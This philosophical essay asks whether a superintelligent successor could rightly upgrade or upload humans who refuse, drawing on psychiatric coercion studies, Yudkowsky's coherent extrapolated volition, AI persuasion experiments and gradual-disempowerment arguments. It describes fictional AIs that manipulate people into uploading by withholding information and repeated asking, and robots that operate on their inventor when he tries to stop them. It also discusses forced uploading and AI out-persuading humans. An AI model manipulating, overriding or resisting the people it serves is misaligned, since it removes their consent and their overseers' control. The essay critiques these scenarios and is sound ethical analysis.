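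A baby is also only weakly connected to the adult it becomes, and nobody thinks that is a reason to keep it a baby. But a baby has no career, marriage or unfinished work to lose. A careful upgrade could preserve an adult's memories and plans, and a slow one could keep each stage close to the one before, so her connection to her later self needn't be as weak as a baby's. A sudden upgrade that also changed what she cared about would be much harder to defend as something done for her.

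McMahan thinks there can still be a strong reason to enhance a being even when the reason isn't for that being's own sake. He calls this reason impersonal, because it is better that somebody lives a richer life than that somebody lives a poorer one. A successor could accept this and upgrade every human on Earth. But it would then be acting to make the world better, so it could no longer excuse using force on people by saying it was looking after them.

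## Whether later approval can justify a change made without consent

Parents who make a child practise the piano often tell her that she will thank them one day. A successor could say the same to Ruth, an imaginary forty-year-old schoolteacher who understands an upgrade well enough and refuses it. The prediction would probably come true. It also seems to give the decision back to Ruth, because the successor can claim to agree with the person she will become instead of claiming to know better than she does.

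Ruth's later approval might matter as late consent, or as evidence that the upgrade was good for her. It is poor consent because she has nothing left to decide by the time she gives it. She may be glad of the result and still think the successor had no right to impose it. She may also forgive the successor, but that would imply it had wronged her. The argument for upgrading Ruth therefore depends mostly on what her approval would be evidence of.

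### Why brainwashing would pass

Suppose a cult kidnaps a man and brainwashes him until he loves its leader and sincerely thanks his kidnappers. If later approval were enough to justify changing someone, it would justify this, and the cult would have done wrong only if the brainwashing had failed. Later approval is a circular test for any change that also produces the approval. A posthuman successor could cause this unintentionally, because an upgrade that changes what someone wants may also make them approve of the upgrade.

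A little probability shows what goes wrong. Let *g* be the chance that a person approves of a change that was good for her, and *b* the chance that she approves of one that was bad for her. By Bayes's theorem, learning that she approves multiplies the odds that the change was good by

*g* / *b*.

Suppose a change is as likely to be good as bad, and 90% of people approve of good changes (*g* = 0.9) but only 30% approve of bad ones (*b* = 0.3). Her approval then raises the odds that the change was good to three to one. If the procedure makes everybody approve, *g* and *b* are both 1, and the odds stay even because her approval shows only that the procedure worked as usual.

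A successor with that much control also couldn't use the test to choose what to do. It could turn Ruth into a contented mathematician, turn her into a contented nun, or leave her alone, and in each case she would be glad of its choice.

Later approval counts for much more when the change itself didn't cause it. A man delirious with fever fights off the nurses, who give him antibiotics anyway, and he thanks them when he recovers. Antibiotics don't make people grateful for antibiotics, so his thanks come from the values he had before he fell ill.

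### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

In the 1970s, the American psychiatrist Alan Stone appealed to this kind of gratitude in his "thank you" theory of involuntary treatment. Roughly, the theory allowed doctors to treat severely ill patients whose illness had impaired their judgment in refusing, if the doctors could expect them to be grateful once they recovered. Atkins made a similar assumption when she compared humans who refuse a cure to a madman. Several research teams have asked patients whether they were grateful.

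In *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity*, Owen, David and colleagues drew on 350 consecutive admissions to an urban psychiatric hospital. They assessed whether each patient had the capacity to decide about treatment on admission. A month later, they checked who had regained it and asked patients whether someone else had needed to decide for them and whether the decision had been the right kind. According to *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*, a news report on the 2009 study, patients who regained full capacity would probably approve, but there was a fair chance that the others would not.

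This supports Stone, since the patients best able to judge were the ones most likely to approve. But doctors may be more inclined to find capacity in patients who agree with them. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* reports that insight (roughly, recognising that one is ill) was the best indicator of capacity in psychotic in-patients. A man who insists that he was never ill and should not have been treated shows little insight by that standard. He is therefore less likely to be judged to have regained capacity, and his complaint is less likely to count against the treatment. A successor could define competence in the same way and end up counting only the opinions of people who were grateful for their upgrade.

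Later approval looks less common in a larger study from the same year by Priebe and colleagues, *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009). They collected records on 1,570 involuntary patients, interviewed half of them in the first week, and interviewed 51% of that half again a year later. Of the roughly 400 people in the second round, a quarter of the original group, 40% considered the original admission justified. The figure for all 1,570 could be anywhere from about 10%, if everyone else disapproved, to about 85%, if everyone else approved. Neither extreme is likely, but 40% may be too high, because patients who resented the hospital may well have avoided its researchers.

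Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were also more likely to approve a year later. Some of the later approval may therefore have begun almost at the start, which makes it weaker evidence that treatment changes unwilling patients' minds.

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports higher approval in ten European countries. Researchers interviewed 1,353 people, two-thirds of the full group, three months after an involuntary admission, and 62.6% approved of the admission. Accounting for the missing third in the same way gives a range of 42% to 75%. These patients had three months to reflect instead of a year, and some were still in hospital, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that approval declines with time.

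Among the patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% approved, compared with 64.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they found no such association for seclusion or restraint. Of these measures, forced medication is most like a forced upgrade because it acts directly on the mind. The patients who received it may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure, so it is hard to know whether the force itself lowered approval.

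*Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients, depending on the study, later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. It also cites a study in which 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said that someone had violated them as a person during their care. A patient could easily think both that the treatment helped and that the staff treated her badly.

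Interviews help explain the percentages. Some patients in *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* said that compulsory treatment had kept them safe or prevented their suicide, and a few had even asked for a supervision order. Others had only given up. In *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward*, one patient doubted that he needed the drugs but took the tablets and kept quiet because he thought that refusing could mean months on a locked ward. An interviewer might easily mistake him for a satisfied patient. Katsakou and colleagues also heard from ambivalent patients, who believed that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that something less coercive might have worked. A survey whose only question is whether the admission was right can't show that these patients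 approved of being helped but not of being forced.

Anorexia may be the closest comparison to an upgrade because it affects what patients want as well as what they believe. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young patients are later grateful for coercion, especially if they have good relationships with their carers and the staff. The review also says that such gratitude doesn't usually justify paternalism in medicine, although some people think anorexia is an exception.

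Even if nearly all patients later approved of their treatment, that would be weak evidence for upgrading Ruth against her will. Their doctors are trying to restore an earlier condition, and a recovered patient can judge the treatment by values she held before she was ill. Ruth has never been posthuman, and no illness has impaired her refusal. The patients' approval is also useful evidence because psychiatrists can't guarantee it. Thanks from everyone a successor upgraded would be weaker evidence than thanks from 63% of a hospital's patients, unless the successor could show that the upgrade hadn't produced them.

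### Three repairs

One way to show this is to ask whether Ruth's values *before* the upgrade would lead her to approve of the result. The brainwashed man fails that test if he used to despise the cult. But Ruth's earlier values include whatever made her refuse. If she refused only because she thought the upgrade would hurt, her other values may well favour it, whereas the test supports her refusal if she wants to go on living a human life and refused for that reason.

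It can be hard to tell which of a person's answers reflects her values. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Later in the survey, when asked to imagine that they could live that long if they exercised, watched their diet and avoided smoking, alcohol and stress, 64% said it would be worth it. A successor could cite the first answer to justify leaving them alone or the second to justify extending their lives. If the successor also predicts what people would later approve of, nobody else can easily check the prediction. People could reduce this problem by writing down in advance which refusals they would want others to override, as some psychiatric patients do before a relapse.

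Another repair is to divide the upgrade into many small steps and ask Ruth whether she approves of each. If she agrees before each step, she has consented and the successor doesn't need her later approval. If it asks only after each step, the first step is already a small forced change.

Small steps also add up. Suppose that each one leaves 99% of Ruth's values in place, and that she approves every time. After 300 steps, about 5% of her original values remain, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A patient brainwasher could use the same method. The order of the steps might matter too, since one sequence could lead her to become a mathematician and another a nun, even if she approved of every step. To prevent this, the successor could check each result against Ruth's original values, but then those values would justify the change, rather than her later approval, and the small steps would only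 make it easier for her to turn back.

The remaining option is to consult a version of Ruth that has a posthuman's knowledge and intelligence but her present values. This removes the most obvious kind of tampering, but it assumes that one can add knowledge without changing values. Suppose Ruth loves bacon, and the better-informed version learns exactly what pigs feel in a slaughterhouse. If it stops wanting bacon, we might say that its values have changed, or that it has discovered what Ruth's concern for animals already implied. If its makers force it to keep wanting bacon, it can't respond properly to what it has learned. Its advice is most reliable when the knowledge Ruth lacks is a plain fact, such as whether the upgrade hurts.

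### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for consulting better-informed people. It developed Yudkowsky's earlier idea that a friendly AI should help people according to their own volition. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, was his answer to what designers should have the first superintelligence do. It starts from the difference between what a person decides and what she wants. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

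The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI builds a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It works out what that person would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His extrapolated self would be horrified by the murder, so the AI doesn't count it as part of his volition.
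3. It takes account of how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody forms their values alone.
4. It includes only those desires that each person would want it to include.
5. It estimates how reliable the result is. Yudkowsky used "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person.
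6. It looks for wishes that cohere across humanity. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%.
7. If the result is too chaotic, it stops without guessing. Otherwise it acts on what humanity coherently wants, which may include replacing CEV with something else.

The circularity problem could return at step 2. When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky said it approximates what would happen if someone performed a set of upgrades on your mind, gave you a year to think, and looked at your opinions after you had grown up for fifty years. CEV therefore uses the predicted opinions of an upgraded Ruth to decide whether to upgrade the real Ruth.

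He was aware of the danger. He wrote that you can ask what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that wiser self, keeping track of the growing distance from your present self. The method fails for a made-up word like "flongy", because nothing tells you which way to start in becoming flongier. With wisdom, the questions start from the person's present values and proceed in small steps. This is a good answer to the charge that the programmers install their own ideals, though it doesn't prevent drift over many rounds.

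The upgraded Ruth may also be very different from the real one. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, the extrapolated people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments. By contrast, Fred's better-informed self differs from him only in knowing where a diamond is.

### If Ruth's better-informed self would accept

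How CEV would treat Ruth's refusal depends partly on why her extrapolated self would withdraw it. Yudkowsky's three distances apply to her as follows.

| Distance | Why her extrapolated self accepts | What the present Ruth makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | She learns that the upgrade doesn't hurt | She readily agrees once somebody explains |
| Medium | She changes her mind after years of education and argument | She disagrees now, but it would become obvious to her in retrospect |
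| Long | She has reasons that only a far greater mind can grasp | She finds them incomprehensible |

Yudkowsky thought that when humans act on a guess about what someone else would want, they are safe only if the guess stays close to what that person wants now. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling in others' lives for their own good. He noted that society makes dangerous exceptions, such as for parents and children. He did not apply the same rule to an AI. He thought a genie that warned Fred his wish would be fatal, then granted it when he insisted, would not be helping Fred.

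Even so, CEV was meant to be cautious about acting on distant wishes. Yudkowsky imagined that our very distant selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop them destroying any. On this principle, an AI should need much better evidence to upgrade Ruth than to stop her doing something she would regret.

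But her refusal fits both descriptions. Upgrading her is a drastic positive act, but if she will otherwise die at eighty-five, a successor could say she would regret refusing. Yudkowsky also weakened the protection in the same essay. Two days after writing it, he came to think that his rules about coherence and influence belonged in a possible future society rather than in the AI's starting instructions, where they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

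He acknowledged that a person's present decision would count for something but might be overridden if "your future self would predictably shriek in horror" at it. He included everyone being "uploaded whether they like it or not" in a list of things that future humanity might accept and we would find shocking. He wasn't recommending this. He argued that people in 1800 would have found much of modern America horrifying, and he doubted that the past should have a veto over the future.

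Another passage is more troubling for Ruth. Yudkowsky considered infants, who might not want to become ordinary humans if an AI extrapolated each of them separately. He suggested that humanity might require immature minds to reach a satisfactory level of development before choosing their own direction, as a six-year-old might have to reach eighteen. He gave no reason to set that level above ordinary adulthood, but CEV leaves the choice of level to extrapolated humanity, whose minds will be far more developed than Ruth's.

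Ruth's extrapolated self doesn't have the final say either, because CEV acts on what humanity wants collectively. Other people's extrapolated selves might want her upgraded even if hers would still refuse. Or everyone's extrapolated self might choose an upgrade for itself and still want the AI to respect the refusals of people who haven't come to the same view. A woman can be glad she learned to swim and still think nobody should have thrown her into the water. The most useful question for Ruth's better-informed self is therefore whether she would want the AI to override the present Ruth, not just whether she would accept the upgrade.

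A reader, Christian Rovner, told Yudkowsky that he was uncomfortable with the coercion CEV might allow. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to propose a procedure that permits coercion. He preferred a collective procedure because humanity could use it to adopt individual rights later, whereas purely individual rights would leave nobody able to change the arrangement. He guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights, but refused to write one into the AI himself because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong. As a safeguard, he considered letting someone look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to switch the whole thing off.

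That person might see what was coming, but Ruth might never get an explanation. Yudkowsky thought a CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Withholding its reasoning keeps people from treating the AI as a god, but someone whose refusal it overrode might not learn why, and so could not point out a mistake.

### Present values that may favour posthuman life

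Perhaps a successor doesn't need to extrapolate very far from people's present values. Bostrom argued that most people's values already give them reason to want posthuman capacities for health, thought and emotion. People spend heavily on medicine and education, and most try to become calmer, kinder or better company. He added that those best placed to judge a further improvement seem especially likely to want it. For example, old people in good health tend to want another healthy year.

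He also noted that humans have explored little of the range of possible lives. He imagined a tribe in a deep valley who learn from a sage that plains, forests and a sea lie beyond the mountains. They can reasonably expect to find something valuable there before they know what it is. That expectation is a good reason to send explorers and a weaker reason for any particular villager to leave, but it is no reason to carry a villager over the mountains without consent.

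Bostrom's argument also fits a theory of value associated with the philosopher David Lewis. In his version, Bostrom says something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. Posthuman life could then already be one of Ruth's values, even though she doesn't want it. Bostrom was careful not to claim too much from this. Nobody alive is perfectly acquainted with posthuman life, and people who knew more might want it less.

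His conclusion was also modest. He argued that most people could benefit from adopting some posthuman way of living. He allowed for exceptions, and one fits Ruth. If someone has a firm and well-considered desire not to become posthuman, he said, that desire could perhaps make becoming posthuman bad for them.

Bostrom's account of how a person survives the change gives a further reason not to force it. He thought the case for survival is strongest when the change is gradual and adds capacities without sacrificing old ones, when the person keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and when she chooses each step freely and competently. He didn't think all of these conditions were necessary. But a forced upgrade fails the last one, so the successor would be a little less sure that the person thanking it is still Ruth.

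Bostrom's best argument on the other side is that everyone has already gone through a comparable change by growing up. He argued that if humans had always matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune.

Growing up is also a counterexample to the view that approval never counts if the change itself produced it. A child who thinks kissing is disgusting becomes an adult who is glad to have got over it, and puberty caused both the change and the gladness. We don't call that brainwashing, but we don't justify puberty by adults' approval of it either. Puberty happens without anyone deciding to impose it, and a child who never grew up would never gain the independence that most children want. Ruth already has that independence, and a successor that upgraded her against her will would take some of it away.

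### Advisers who have become someone else

Philosophers had doubts about ideal advisers before anyone proposed building one. David Sobel questioned whether a single adviser could know what every possible life is like from the inside. Someone who has lived in a city can't also know what it is like to have known only life in an Amish village. If the adviser forgets the city to find out, she can no longer compare the two lives. An adviser to Ruth would have to know both what posthuman life is like and what it is like to live as a human who has known nothing better.

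Sobel also pointed out that a fully informed adviser might see an ordinary life the way we would see life after severe brain damage, and might even conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. A successor that accepts such advice without question has a reason to upgrade Ruth at almost any risk. The adviser may be right about how much better her own life is, but Ruth doesn't experience her life as a damaged version of the adviser's.

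Connie Rosati raised the related problem of authority. Someone who has absorbed that much information and experience may have changed so much that an ordinary person has no reason to adopt her judgement. Ruth could ask why this stranger's preferences should count as what Ruth really wants. Yudkowsky's measure of distance partly answers this by giving the stranger less influence the harder she is to explain. But the greatest posthuman goods are probably the hardest to explain, so the stranger would have the least influence in the cases where a successor would most want to rely on her preferences.

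L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and having it changes what you care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try it. But you would be deciding as a human, without the preferences they gained by becoming vampires.

Bostrom accepts much of this about posthuman emotions. He suggests that we may be like children who can't see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. Ruth therefore can't rationally refuse by claiming to know that posthuman life would be worse. She can refuse because she prefers the life she knows or doesn't want to become someone with different concerns. The vampires' testimony doesn't show that either reason is mistaken. If they had been free to turn back and few had, that would count for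 more than their testimony, provided they could still appreciate what they had given up.

If Agar is right that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, they may no longer be able to appreciate what they gave up. Bostrom replies that greater abilities needn't spoil simpler pleasures, since someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. That seems true of pleasures, but Agar's worry also covers the things people organise their lives around. A chess grandmaster can still enjoy noughts and crosses with her daughter, but she won't devote her career to it. A posthuman Ruth might likewise enjoy an evening with her husband and her old pupils while no longer caring much about her marriage or her teaching.

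Ruth would then approve of the upgrade partly because she had stopped caring about what she lost. A successor could find out whether the present Ruth would have accepted that loss only by describing it to her beforehand, and she has already refused.

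## Whether humans who refuse could stay free and unchanged

Even if a successor accepts Ruth's refusal and sincerely promises never to upgrade anyone who says no, she could still end up posthuman, or stay human with little control over her life, without the successor breaking its word. It might talk her into agreeing. It might leave her alone but recruit her grandchildren. It might have to take charge of her to keep her safe. Or she might go on refusing and find that nobody needs her work as a schoolteacher any more, or any other work a human can do.

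### Talking people round

The most attractive portrayal of someone being persuaded to change is in Marc Stiegler's 1989 short story *The Gentle Seduction*. Its heroine works with trees near Mount Rainier, thinks of herself as normal, and becomes involved with a man who works with computers. Over a very long life she accepts nanobots, headbands, rejuvenation and eventually immortality, and becomes something far beyond human. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in a short note that shares the story's title, observes that each technology worries her until she tries it: "And then, it just didn't seem to matter".

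In *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a *My Little Pony* fan fiction by Iceman, people agree to everything that happens to them. According to the plot summary on TV Tropes, a website about storytelling devices, a games studio builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI wants people to upload into its game but needs their consent. It doesn't lie to the studio's staff, but it chooses what to leave out. It also arranges people's circumstances so that their own choices lead them toward uploading, and it doesn't consider this coercion. If someone refuses, the AI keeps asking, and TV Tropes notes that it will accept a yes given in anger or frustration.

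Everyone who uploads in Iceman's story has agreed to it, just as Stiegler's heroine agreed to her upgrades. But she could have turned down any of them and gone back to her trees, whereas people who refuse Celest-A.I. have to watch civilisation slowly collapse as everyone else leaves. *miniscule probabilities* (2008), a blog post about politics and technology, holds that consent is legitimate only to the extent that it is informed and "nonduressed". By that standard, the AI's offers would fail even if it told people the whole truth, because it has made refusing so unpleasant.

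The essay *MLP* reports that readers split about evenly between seeing the story as a utopia and as a horrifying dystopia. Someone who looks only at how satisfied the uploaded people are could easily approve of the result and overlook how the AI got them to agree to be uploaded.

Asking repeatedly is enough to wear down almost anyone, even without much skill. Suppose that Ruth is firmly against upgrading but has one day in a thousand when she is so tired or miserable that she would say yes. If a successor asks her every day for ten years, the chance that it gets a yes is

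1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

If the successor has to get the same answer on three days in a row, and her bad days are independent, the chance falls to about four in a million. Bad days tend to cluster, so a sensible rule would space the answers weeks apart. Such a rule protects her from her own lapses, but not from a successor that can really change her mind.

As *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) complained, nobody has built anything like Celest-A.I. The paper argued that existing systems don't single-mindedly maximise a goal. But an AI can be persuasive without doing that, and researchers can already measure how persuasive AI is.

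In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI arguing for the proposal, a human arguing for it, or an AI chatting about something neutral, and did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

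| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points, compared with the neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last figure compares the debaters with AI in a single experiment, while the others use an average across experiments, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had weeks to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

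Some of these results are bad news for people who want to refuse. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. In the fourth experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

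Still, a shift of about 13 points on a policy question falls far short of getting almost anyone to agree to almost anything. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters that were probably not central to most of their lives. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. But Save the Children kept the money, and an upgrade would be much harder to undo than a donation of a few pence.

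This suggests making people wait before an upgrade, with no contact from the successor in the meantime. If attitudes to upgrading behaved like attitudes to British policy, about 85% of the effect of a persuasive conversation would fade within ten months. Limiting how quickly and how much a successor can say might help too. Current AI seems to be more persuasive than coached debaters because it writes more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters.

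A superintelligence might need only fifty words to persuade someone, so I would trust the waiting period more than the word limit. The strictest rule would let successors help only those who ask. Ruth could then ask about upgrades whenever she liked, but no successor could approach her. She would also need someone else to check what a successor told her, because whether study participants thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the amount of inaccurate information in the conversation.

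People would accept some offers with little persuasion. Corbin predicted in 2001 that the Amish, who reject much modern technology on religious grounds, would find "a mercifully offered nano-repair" even harder to resist than electricity and telephones. He is probably right, but accepting a repair needn't lead to accepting everything else. Lorrey pointed out in 2000 that the Amish don't oppose technology as such, and he recalled seeing an Amish farmer use a team of horses to pull a big steam harvester down a paved road. The Amish have lived among more powerful neighbours for three centuries by deciding on each invention separately.

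### The children of people who refuse

The Amish also have to persuade their own children. According to Lorrey, young people may spend years sampling the outside world, and come back only if they decide to marry and settle down as Amish. That account makes the choice sound freer than it usually is, since most live at home during those years and their families badly want them to stay. Still, they become full members only if they choose baptism.

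John Grigg, another member of the Extropians' list, contrasted this with some religious Russian communities in Alaska. At university he had befriended a woman who grew up in one, found it stifling, and left to avoid a marriage her parents wanted. Grigg didn't know whether these communities let their young people go out and look around, but he thought the Amish were shrewd to do so because it was the best way to keep them from leaving for good.

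Courts have had to decide how much parents may do to keep children in the community they were born into. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. The parents believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation and their community's way of life. Wisconsin argued that it had a duty to the children, some of whom might leave the community and need an education. The court thought another year or two of school would make little difference, since Amish teenagers kept learning practical work at home and could support themselves.

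Justice William Douglas disagreed in part. He thought the children's future was at stake more than their parents', and that courts should ask children of that age what they want. Only one of the three children in the case had testified about her own views.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this concern in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He argued that some of a child's rights are held in trust until she grows up. A baby can't choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to choose by making the choice impossible before she is old enough. Her parents may raise her in their own way of life as long as they don't prepare her only for that.

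A successor could use the idea of an open future against people who refuse. If an open future means having as many options as possible, the successor should upgrade every baby at birth, because posthumans have the most options. But Feinberg's idea of a trust suggests a better reading. A trustee should have a girl's inheritance ready when she grows up, but needn't first turn it into the largest possible fortune. A child who grows up human can still become posthuman at twenty-one, but upgrading her at birth would permanently rule out a human childhood. This defence fails if upgrades work only on infants, because waiting would then also take a choice away from her.

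Even on the reading that favours parents, someone has to keep the choice to leave available. The child must learn that there is an outside world, and learn enough to live in it. Her parents must not alter her brain to make her terrified of leaving. If she goes, someone has to give her a home and stop her family from forcing her back. The woman from Alaska could leave partly because Anchorage had a university and Alaska would not have enforced the marriage. If parents are free to refuse all contact with outsiders, their daughter has a right to leave that she cannot use.

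So a successor that respects children can't leave such a village entirely alone. It would have to send a visitor to explain the offer to every eighteen-year-old, and that visitor could easily be the kind of persuader the adults needed protection from. The visitor would have to follow the same rules about waiting and not asking again. Perhaps people who had grown up in the village and left could explain the offer instead. They would remember living there, but by then they would also be very persuasive.

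Whether a village survives this depends on how many children its people have. If each couple has *c* children and a share *r* of them stay, each generation is

*cr* / 2

times as large as the one before. With two children per couple and 90% staying, only about 35% of the population is left after ten generations. With six children, the village survives even if almost two-thirds of them leave. Lorrey used this point to explain why the Amish had flourished while the Shakers, who were celibate, had died out.

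Large families create the opposite problem. If each couple has six children and 85% of them stay, a village of 1,000 would grow to more than eleven million people in ten generations. Eirikur Hallgrimsson, whom Lorrey was answering, had already imagined Amish who could not expand because the rest of the galaxy had become computing material. Outsiders would eventually have to give such a community more land, limit its births or let its people go hungry.

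### Guardians

In September 2000, Leitl suggested a way to make room for the Amish. He expected immature uploads to be detailed copies of human brains and still very human. Mature uploads would have edited themselves heavily and would run a thousand to a million times faster than we do, using a fraction of the resources. He thought everyone else would depend on the mature uploads' kindness for protection from artificial minds. When J. R. Molloy asked him what was wrong with letting the Amish go extinct, Leitl answered, "In principle, nothing", but said that as a human he would object.

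He would therefore offer the Amish a choice, forcibly upload those who refused, and erase their memory of it so that life seemed to go on as before. They could farm as they always had, with repeated opportunities to leave, for as long as he could spare the resources. He conceded that this was where things became "ethically iffy".

The Amish in Leitl's plan would keep their farms, families and beliefs, so he could say he had changed nothing they would notice. But he would have overruled the one decision he asked them to make, and they couldn't object because they wouldn't know. They would also be living on his computer, where he could pause or edit them. This plan is hard to reconcile with his later attack on the Sysop.

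In his reply, Molloy asked sarcastically whether Leitl would also upload Hitlerists, Stalinists, mass murderers and child molesters. He meant to show that the idea was insane, but a guardian that saved everybody would face this problem, because it would save people who are dangerous to one another. It would then have to watch them, separate them or let some of them hurt the rest, and any of these choices would make it responsible for what happens inside the villages as well as at their borders.

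Three months earlier, in a thread about uploaded Amish, list members had discussed whether life under such a guardian would be worth having. Martin Ling said he would rather be enslaved, with some chance of escape, than make a gesture of defiance and be annihilated. J. Goard replied that "being the pet of a god" need not violate Extropian principles. He said it would depend on the god, which might put its pets in challenging environments to see how they adapted and grew. He thought nobody would want to be a pet forever, but a pet could grow a great deal before it was able to stop being one.

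This is a reasonable hope for an Extropian, who wants to grow. But Ruth doesn't want to become posthuman, so she would remain a pet forever. The god would also choose the challenges she had to adapt to, which would leave her little self-direction.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the story that led to his novel *The Humanoids*, shows what can go wrong when a guardian only wants people to be safe. Its robots must serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they apply the last rule so strictly that they stop people from driving, using tools or doing anything else that might hurt them. They give drugs or brain surgery to those who remain unhappy. When the robots' inventor tries to stop them, they operate on him, and afterward he is cheerful and believes he only imagined inventing them. The hero ends the story with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to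 do.

Most of this comes from protecting people against risks they choose for themselves. A guardian could instead keep out other successors, stop attacks, and let people take risks such as climbing mountains. The harder case is a disaster that will kill everyone who stays unmodified.

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) describes such a disaster. People living as software learn that a burst of gamma rays is about to hit Earth, and two of them go to warn those who still live in bodies and offer them uploading. Many suspect a trick or don't believe the warning, and the burst wrecks the natural systems that bodies depend on. Leitl would have saved them by force, but Egan's rescuers mostly have to watch the deaths of people who would have accepted the offer if they had trusted it.

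If the software people had been powerful enough to shield the planet, they could have protected everyone without asking anyone to accept an upgrade. A strong enough guardian could likewise disarm dangerous people instead of rewriting them. In both cases the guardian deals with the danger and leaves the person unchanged, but everyone then depends on the guardian.

Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, discusses the idea that coercion is wrong because it puts the victim under someone else's power. He raises the difficulty that a mugger's victim may be a mayor or the head of a bank, and so far more powerful than the mugger in every lasting way. That difficulty doesn't arise with successors, because they would be more powerful than Ruth during any confrontation and for the rest of her life.

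The successors would be more powerful than Ruth even if they never confronted her. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. By that standard, Ruth would be unfree under almost any guardian strong enough to keep other successors away. If freedom only means that nobody stops you from doing what you want, she might be freer than anyone alive today.

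Even optimistic plans include machine guardians. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, summarised a successful future in which designers make AI safe and a tax on computing pays for a vast welfare system. Later, people can merge with machines and leave the planet, upload themselves, or stay on Earth unaugmented. Machine systems watch over both the augmented and the unaugmented.

Pettit would give people some control over powerful governments through elections, courts and the ability to object. Humans could have such control over a guardian only if its designers provided for it, perhaps through the democratic override that Bostrom suggested. The designers could also create several guardians, each able to stop the others from entering the villages. They might all agree to enter one day, but that is less likely than a single guardian changing its mind. Either arrangement would make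 Ruth's position more secure, though I can't see how to make it as secure as a posthuman's.

### When nobody needs humans

The plan in the newsletter depends on somebody continuing to pay for the welfare system. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to doubt that anyone would. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
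2. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these roles, institutions replace people with it, and those that don't replace them fall behind.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to respond to what people want.
4. Losses in one area weaken people in others. For instance, companies without workers can lobby governments that no longer depend on income tax.

This can happen without any AI being hostile or seizing power, and without a sudden breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version that ends with people displaced by AI from economically viable jobs and unable to afford basic necessities.

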